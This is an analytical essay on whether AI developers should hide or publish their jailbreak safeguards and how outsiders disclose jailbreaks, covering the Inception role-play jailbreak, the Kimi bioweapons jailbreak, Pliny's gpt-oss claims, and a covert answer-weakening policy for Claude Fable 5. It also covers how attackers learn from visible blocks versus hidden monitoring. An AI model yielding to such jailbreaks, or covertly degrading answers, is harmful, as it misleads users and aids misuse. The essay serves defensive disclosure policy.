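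The formula also treats every hour of testing as equally useful. Anderson points out that a program can seem reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then a second tester can quickly find several flaws. If a company's staff have similar testing habits, their later hours are less useful than the formula assumes, and outsiders' hours are more useful.

Rare flaws favour attackers whether the design is open or secret. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find. An attacker who needs only one will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about 0.1%. Safeguards on language models may well resemble this case, since people can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways.

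### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, concluded that hiding a defence works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one, and can't easily tell one another what they learned. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. In a post to a security mailing list, *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), he described his project as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside encryption.

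An attacker with an account can send a chatbot thousands of requests at little cost and without physical danger. But the chatbot runs on the developer's computers. Swire, in a reply quoted in Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), pointed out that people can't keep attacking a program on someone else's system without continuous access to it. A developer can reduce the number of attempts by banning accounts, though how much depends on how easily banned attackers can return under other names.

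Attackers also learn from each attempt. A reply of "blocked" or "not blocked" gives at most one bit of information, so in theory 20 replies could single out one possibility in a million, although real attackers learn much less from each. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without noticing. A classifier that visibly blocks a request is like the pit, while monitoring stored conversations is more like the camera, because the attacker learns nothing until the developer bans him, and even then he may not know which message gave him away. A developer should therefore gain more from hiding how it monitors conversations than from hiding how its classifiers work.

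Defenders can easily misjudge how much attackers learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) warns that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work out a problem. Swire agreed in a comment that the amount is often hard to estimate.

Finally, jailbreakers communicate well with one another. Swire's example was video games, whose players posted secrets and cheat codes online almost as soon as a game came out. Jailbreakers often share their methods just as quickly, though some try to keep them private.

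A classifier on a public chatbot therefore meets none of Swire's conditions well. His remedy is for the defender to change the hidden defences unpredictably between attacks, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned earlier. Daily retraining, as in the hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues, would partly do this, but it would also make honest researchers' earlier results useless.

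### What a developer can hide

"Secrecy" covers at least five different things, and they affect attackers and honest testers differently. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| What the developer hides | What secrecy costs a malicious attacker | What secrecy costs an honest tester |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | A lot at first, because the attacker may trust a deliberately weakened answer; less after somebody notices | A great deal, because nobody can test a safeguard they don't know about |
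| What it blocks | Little, because the attacker can ask and see | A lot, because the tester can't tell a failure from a permitted answer |
| How it works | Some time, spent guessing at weak points | A lot, because a test that ignores the design may make the safeguard look stronger than it is |
| Its weights | A lot, because the attacker has to practise on the live service, where the developer can watch | A lot, because the tester can't look inside it or keep a copy to test again |
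| The reason for a refusal | Some time, because the attacker can't tell which layer stopped the request | Some accuracy, because the tester can't say which layer worked or report a false positive properly |

Secrecy about the weights is the easiest to justify. Someone who stole a classifier could practise against it in private, without being monitored or banned, and use only finished attacks on the real system. Hiding a model's weights protects it only partly, because strings that Zou and colleagues prepared on open models also worked on some closed ones. Secrecy about what a safeguard blocks is the hardest to justify, because it harms honest people much more than it hinders attackers.

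### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested how far users would accept hidden safeguards. Its 319-page system card, which sets out safety information about the model, described limits on requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) says these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", unlike those on biology and cybersecurity, and that Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model. Instead, Anthropic would weaken the answer, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals, according to the rest of the passage, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

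Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have run into the limits often. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and their total traffic was average for their number, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The true share is probably lower, because organisations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

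Anthropic told the public that the safeguard existed and roughly what it covered, but hid each use of it. In Swire's terms, this made the safeguard work like a camera that attackers don't notice, rather than a pit they discover by falling in. A rival company that doesn't know it has been stopped has no reason to look for a way round, though it could still become suspicious and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

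Secrecy would have harmed honest researchers more. If Fable 5 gave a poor answer to a question about training AI models, they could not have told whether the model lacked the ability, had been weakened or had simply made a mistake. Tests of its skill at AI research would have underestimated it by an unknown amount, and users could not have reported false positives because they would not have known about them.

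Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from supporters of open models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hold back academic research.

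Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the model through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records, in a note dated 11 June, that an earlier version had described the original safeguards. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This may be partly because the safeguards are now visible, since a visible block is easier to probe and the company may need to block more borderline requests to compensate.

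The reasons for the limits also matter. A follow-up to Swire's work, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates secrecy meant to improve security from secrecy meant to beat rivals. Fable 5's limits could have served both purposes. Anthropic told reporters that it wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in AI models and chips, but according to the system card, the company's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work, including competitive ones, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals.

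### A published list and a leaked prompt

In July Anthropic took the opposite approach with its cybersecurity classifiers and published what they are meant to block. The list gave honest testers a standard and told attackers little that they couldn't already learn by trying requests on Fable 5. Before it came out, someone who got Fable 5 to write a small exploit could not know whether Anthropic would count it as a failure, and a disagreement over what counted as a failure had contributed to the model's suspension in June.

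The list still leaves gaps. Anthropic says the list describes the classifiers' intended behaviour, which may change. Anthropic also does not say which subjects outside their scope, such as fraud and web scraping, other classifiers block and which it considers harmless. A tester who got help with one of these subjects would therefore not know whether a safeguard had failed.

Anthropic sees no cybersecurity risk in people extracting Fable 5's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Cato Networks disagrees, arguing that an attacker who knows the exact wording can work around each clause instead of probing blindly, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As evidence, Cato cites Trim's hacking tool, which he said drew on a leaked copy of the prompt.

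Cato's argument is reasonable in principle, but Trim's tool is poor evidence for it. Trim used the leaked text to write instructions for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so this isn't a case of anyone working around the clauses of Fable 5's own prompt. A copy of the prompt also reveals nothing about how the separate classifiers score a request. Kerckhoffs's rule supports Anthropic's policy, because every user's conversation contains the system prompt and a safeguard that depended on hiding it would be fragile. Publishing the prompt also helps honest testers check whether odd behaviour comes from the instructions or the model's training.

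### Results that nobody can repeat

Secrecy does the most damage to science when the systems being studied also keep changing. In their 2025 paper *Position*, which doubts whether research on attacks against language models is making progress, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr point out that companies keep many influential models closed and update them without announcement. Researchers often don't know which version they tested. They are also testing a whole system, which may include filters on the questions and answers, so they can't tell which part produced a result.

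Suppose one team reports that an attack works 40% of the time, and six months later another team gets 10%. The developer may have fixed the model, added a classifier or banned the accounts the first team used, or the second team may have run the attack badly. The second team could find out by rerunning the attack on the original version, but only if the model is open. Researchers can't compare results from different months on a closed model, whether they are testing attacks or defences.

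Even a little openness helps researchers study a secret defence. Because OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5, Shen and colleagues could tell when popular ChatGPT jailbreaks had stopped working, though they still had to infer why.

Fable 5 changed even faster. In its first two months Anthropic made the limits on AI development visible, added a cybersecurity classifier and loosened the biology classifier, so four sets of safeguards ran under one model name. Anthropic announced all three changes, which is better than making them silently, but outsiders can't go back and test the earlier sets. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in July, but that is little evidence of how robust the biology classifier Anthropic introduced in August is. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic still bars dual-use work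 in areas such as virology and toxicology, but knowing what is blocked doesn't replace testing the new classifier.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered, partly secret defences have clearly protected users from harmful content. They worry that such defences prevent rigorous tests, so the apparent gain in safety may come with a loss of understanding. They concede that newer models generally seem harder to attack, but think this reflects progress on typical attacks much more than on the worst ones. Rando and Carlini work for Anthropic, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders who want more access.

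### The developers' case, and some middle courses

Part of Swire's later work supports the developers. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. He concludes that it helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves and there is no way to inform only them. For example, the maker of a program that runs on millions of computers can't tell its customers how to fix a flaw without criminals finding out.

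A chatbot's developer is more like a military commander, who can improve a defence without telling the enemy. Only the developer can repair the safeguard, and it can do so for every user at once. Caution also makes more sense for chatbots because a company can't take back instructions for a weapon the way it can patch software after an attack. The main weakness in this argument is that other AI companies are defenders too. Timm and colleagues argue that SpaceXAI could have protected Grok better by copying its competitors' published defences.

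Vetted access is one compromise. Anthropic still releases its strongest model in two forms with different safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A developer could give selected testers both forms, along with the classifier's score for each request. The testers could then see how close each attack came to succeeding and how much dangerous help the safeguard had removed, without the developer publishing anything. But the developer chooses the testers and usually makes them sign non-disclosure agreements, so other researchers have to trust results they can't check.

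Researchers could also build a public replica of a defence. Anthropic's papers explain how it generates training examples from written rules, so an academic team could write its own rules and train a similar classifier to guard an open model. Anyone could attack the replica many times, with full knowledge of how it works, and rerun the test years later. A weakness in the replica might come from the general design or only from the team's own rules and training data. To find out, vetted testers could run the same attacks on the commercial system and publish only how often the results agreed.

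An easier step would be to give each set of safeguards a version number and a date, as developers often do for models. Attackers would learn little from a version number, and researchers could at least tell when two results come from different systems. Developers could go further and release a classifier's weights some time after replacing it, which would let outsiders check old claims about its robustness. But the new classifier may share the old one's weaknesses, so a developer would first need to test how many attacks on the old classifier still work on the new one.

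## What changes when the attacks are kept secret?

An outsider who breaks a safeguard has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the technique warns every developer at once but also reveals it to anyone who wants to misuse it. Telling only one developer keeps the technique from criminals, but other companies with the same weakness may never hear of it. Outsiders mostly choose between immediate publication, coordinated disclosure (telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed delay) and a private bounty under a confidentiality agreement.

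| | Immediate publication | Coordinated disclosure | Private bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | Everyone at once | The developer, then everyone | The developer |
| Time to a fix | Public pressure, but attackers can use it meanwhile | A deadline, if the developer answers | Up to the developer |
| Do other developers hear? | Yes, if they are watching | Yes, if the finder or a coordinator tells them | Only if the developer tells them or lets the finder do so |
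| Who can check the fix? | Anyone | Anyone, after publication | Participants, who can't publish the result |

### Publishing at once

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, and started a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss did about as well as its o4-mini model on standard jailbreak tests. Almost immediately after the release, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have broken the models' safeguards on subjects from illegal drugs to a nerve agent. He posted this publicly instead of submitting it to OpenAI, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The list of subjects doesn't show how useful the models' answers were.

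Publishing an attack puts pressure on the developer, but it doesn't guarantee a quick fix. The ChatGPT jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were public in the spring of 2023, and many still worked in June. A complete fix was impossible for gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Publishing an attack helps other attackers more when the finder posts the technique than when they post only the results. Screenshots of a model's answers give criminals little to use, but they also give other researchers little to test. When Pliny posted his results on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could examine the examples and dispute them, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. Other people had to weigh Pliny's screenshots against Anthropic's description of them.

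### Telling the developer first

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a researcher typically gives the maker a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes an attempt to do the same for jailbreaks. The centre, part of Carnegie Mellon University and sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, passes reports of flaws to the affected companies. A researcher had reported a role-play technique called Inception, which worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

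The centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral 50 days before it published its note on 25 April 2025. Meta had 38 days' notice and X, whose chatbot is Grok, had 17. The note also covered a second technique, which worked on seven of the eight services.

The centre wrote that various affected companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but of the seven companies with entries in the note, only DeepSeek has a statement. DeepSeek said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and standing instructions in the example, and that the company considered Inception a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The centre then marked DeepSeek "not affected", although the note also lists it among the services on which the technique worked. The entries don't show which companies had fixed anything.

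The British security company Mindgard had even more trouble getting a developer to respond. In July 2026 it found that two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, would give advice on biological weapons and assassinations after a jailbreak. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. It published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

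Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and had begun an internal review. The Israeli news site ynet reports that Moonshot also criticised the decision to publish, and that Mindgard defended the decision and said it had left out the key details. Mindgard had tried to follow the software custom, but Moonshot did not respond to its emails alone.

Whether this was a miss remains disputed, though Moonshot has contested less than Anthropic did with Pliny. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests, so it had tested for this kind of harm. A model can refuse most such requests and still be vulnerable to one technique, as the academic attacks on published defences showed. But Moonshot has not said whether the technique was new to it, and according to Ghosh, in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons,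 assassinations*, Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work.

### Reporting in private

A private bounty offers outsiders money and permission to test in exchange for confidentiality. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they may not discuss any jailbreak, the test questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

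These terms matter most when a technique also works on other companies' models. Suppose a participant finds a jailbreak that works on Claude and suspects it also works on ChatGPT. The participant needs Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. Anthropic is free to warn OpenAI itself, but the published terms don't commit it to doing so.

The terms also set no date on which the secrecy ends, and this has a cost because somebody else may find the same technique. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that a malicious attacker discovers it independently. (The figure is invented.) The chance that this happens within *w* weeks is:

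*P* = 1 − 0.95^*w*

After 60 days, or about 8.6 weeks, *P* is 36%, and after a year it is 93%. If the developer fixes the flaw within two weeks, the chance that an attacker found it first is only about 10%. Secrecy gives a developer time to make a quick repair, but it protects people much less when the repair takes months, and it doesn't protect customers of other companies that never learned they needed to make one.

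Secrecy has other advantages when testers get more access than customers do. OpenAI gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without any safeguards, and internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude and its classifiers at different stages of development, and they found several prompt injection attacks and a new universal jailbreak. Both companies would have had good reason to refuse that kind of access to people who could publish at will.

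A developer can also reveal that a jailbreak exists without explaining how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 system card that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had privileged access before release, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack help, often within hours. FAR.AI published a leaderboard the same month and reported finding none in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, since the institute had more access and OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards before release. But someone who saw only the leaderboard would have overestimated the model's safeguards, and the public is in that position whenever a private finding isn't disclosed at all.

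### Why software rules fit jailbreaks badly

The software rules assume that a flaw belongs to one product, that its maker can repair it, and that the repair lasts. All three are doubtful for jailbreaks.

A weakness in an AI safeguard may have no repair, or repairing it may make the model too much worse at legitimate work, a trade-off that software patches seldom involve. In June 2026 Willison quoted an argument that the prompts that had led to the suspension of Fable 5 worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches. Anthropic later built a classifier and acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless coding work, which supports part of the argument. But if Anthropic is right that the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, the claim that no repair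 was possible is weaker.

Eight services shared the weakness that Inception exploited. Each company could repair only its own product, so an attacker who lost access through one could try the next. Telling all the companies early would have helped, but each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. Longpre and Appel point out that reporting a flaw before companies have a repair ready is riskier when the flaw transfers between systems.

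The last problem is that a blocked technique can work again. Shen and colleagues restored much of a blocked jailbreak's success by changing a tenth of its words. A researcher writing in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, makes the more serious complaint that a jailbreak worked again with no changes. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of his account, he had worked with members of the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon and found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

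A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one of them, Inception. He says that Claude was still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts and that Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

If he is right, this is a worse failure than a missed flaw, because Anthropic knew of the technique and had its exact wording. CERT had notified the company of a jailbreak called Inception in March 2025, more than a year earlier. But "resolved" could have meant several things. Anthropic may have fixed the model it was selling at the time and then released others without the fix, since a new model has new weights and sometimes new classifiers. It may have decided that the answers contained nothing dangerous and closed the report. Or it may have blocked the technique only for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, while the researcher tried it on others. This is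 only his account, and an outsider would need the dates, the model versions and the answers to choose between these explanations.

He also connects his finding with incidents in which Claude agents got into outside systems. This link is weak because, according to Anthropic, the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 happened during misconfigured evaluations. That is a different failure from a user persuading a chatbot to ignore its safeguards.

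### One policy with two sets of rules

Transluce, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, has tried to adapt the software rules rather than copy them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. This covers ordinary software flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that give help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. If Transluce thinks the flaw transfers to other systems, it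 may also tell their developers and the companies that host the affected model.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice for behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, extremist content and bad responses to people in mental distress. It asks whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would protect the public or only stop customers from choosing a safer product. A criminal gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters its users, so there is less reason to keep that flaw secret.

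The requirement for a fix is difficult to apply. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but a developer may be able to block one version of a universal jailbreak without having a fix for the underlying weakness. The Amazon finding would also be a hard case. It concerned cyberattacks, which suggests that the security rules apply, but if the argument that Willison quoted is correct, no acceptable fix existed, so the finding fails the third condition. Transluce would then have more discretion over a finding that the US government took seriously enough to restrict a product.

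The exceptions to the policy address two of the problems above. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for downloadable models that nobody can patch. It may also withhold some of the working attacks from the developer, so that it can later check whether the flaw is fixed. Suppose Transluce finds 100 prompts that work and sends the developer 20. After the repair, all 20 fail. If 60 of the other 80 still work, the developer has blocked particular wordings and left most of the weakness in place. If only two still work, the repair probably fixed the weakness itself. This follows the ordinary scientific practice of testing a system on examples that weren't used to build it.

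A fixed limit of 60 days also changes the developer's incentives. Moonshot's silence would not have delayed Transluce beyond 25 September, and Mindgard's publication on 12 September was within that limit. By contrast, a company that receives a report through its own bounty program can postpone the repair without outsiders noticing.

### What deters outsiders from reporting

Many outsiders never get as far as choosing a route, because testing itself carries risks. One is breaking a company's terms. Longpre and Appel note that these terms often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of those words covers much ordinary research. For example, a study that sends a chatbot 10,000 test prompts is clearly automatic data collection.

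The company can enforce its terms without going to court by closing the account. Its monitoring catches criminals, but also graduate students who send the same requests for research, and the company can't easily tell them apart. A researcher who loses an account in the middle of a study loses access to the system being studied, and opening another under a different name looks even more like an attack. Anthropic's bounty avoids this by giving the people it accepts a separate copy of the model for authorised testing, but hobbyists and most academics don't have one.

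American copyright law adds some uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides on temporary exemptions, and researchers already had one for security testing. Supporters of AI red-teaming asked for another to cover research on bias and harmful outputs in generative AI. The Librarian refused it in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

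That reasoning suggests that copyright law is a smaller threat to people who test chatbots than they had feared. It also means that an exemption would not have helped them much, because a company could still have banned them for breaking its terms.

Invitation-only programmes exclude some people who are willing to work within the rules. When Anthropic (2025) opened a bounty on unreleased classifiers that May, it said that limiting the group allowed it to give timely feedback on submissions. That is reasonable, since an expert has to grade every report. But selection favours people with a track record, and the hobbyist community's most useful members have sometimes been people nobody would have picked in advance.

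Nationality can also limit who may test a model. While the American export order of June 2026 was in force, a researcher in London or Seoul could not legally have tested Fable 5, even with Anthropic's permission. The effect was short-lived, but a longer order of the same kind would exclude most of the world's outside attackers from the work and give foreign criminals a reason to use somebody else's account.

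### Safe harbours, standard reports and a shared centre

Longpre, Appel and their 32 co-authors propose a remedy for each of these obstacles. The first is a safe harbour, in which the developer publishes rules for testing and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. To be useful, the promise also has to cover account bans, which are more common than lawsuits. The hard part is telling honest testers from criminals who claim to be testers. Requiring researchers to register first would help, but it would exclude people who want to stay anonymous.

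They also want developers to replace the plain email address that many offer, since emails can go unanswered, as they did at Moonshot. In its place would be a reporting system that lets a researcher report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and repairs the flaw. Each report would follow a standard form with the system tested, the time, a description, instructions for reproducing the flaw, the policy it violates and tags to help the developer set priorities. For harmful outputs, the form would include how often they appear, because a developer learns much more from "It worked on 9 of 50 attempts" than from a screenshot of one success.

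A standard reporting form would have made the IEEE Spectrum dispute easier to settle. If both of the researcher's reports had recorded the model version, the date and the success rate, anyone with both could have seen whether Anthropic had released a new model without the old fix or had never fixed the flaw. Anthropic would still have had to explain what it meant by "resolved".

Finally, Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every company affected, including those that supply data or host models. This remedy best fits techniques like Inception, because the finder would not have to work out which companies were vulnerable or have a contact at each one. The center would also collect working jailbreaks in one place, which would attract thieves, and it would need rules on which companies may see a report before a repair is ready.

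Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic provide any concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Participants in the two companies' programmes for the worst weapons can't see the criteria for judging submissions. Anthropic also opened a programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 in July 2026. Permission to test under a bounty gives a safe harbour only to researchers admitted to the programme.

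The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy, and Transluce wrote one to comply. Under its policy, Transluce may refuse to give advance warning of a flaw to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has retaliated against researchers. This gives developers that want time to fix flaws before the public hears of them a reason to protect the people who might report them. The incentive is stronger the more evaluators adopt such a policy, and it is weak for a developer that ignores reports anyway, as Moonshot did at first.

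The CERT Coordination Center already does part of what the proposed centre would do, but it cannot compel companies to answer. When it handled Inception, it reached seven companies with one report, which a lone researcher would have struggled to do. In six of the seven entries it then published, it noted that it had received no statement.
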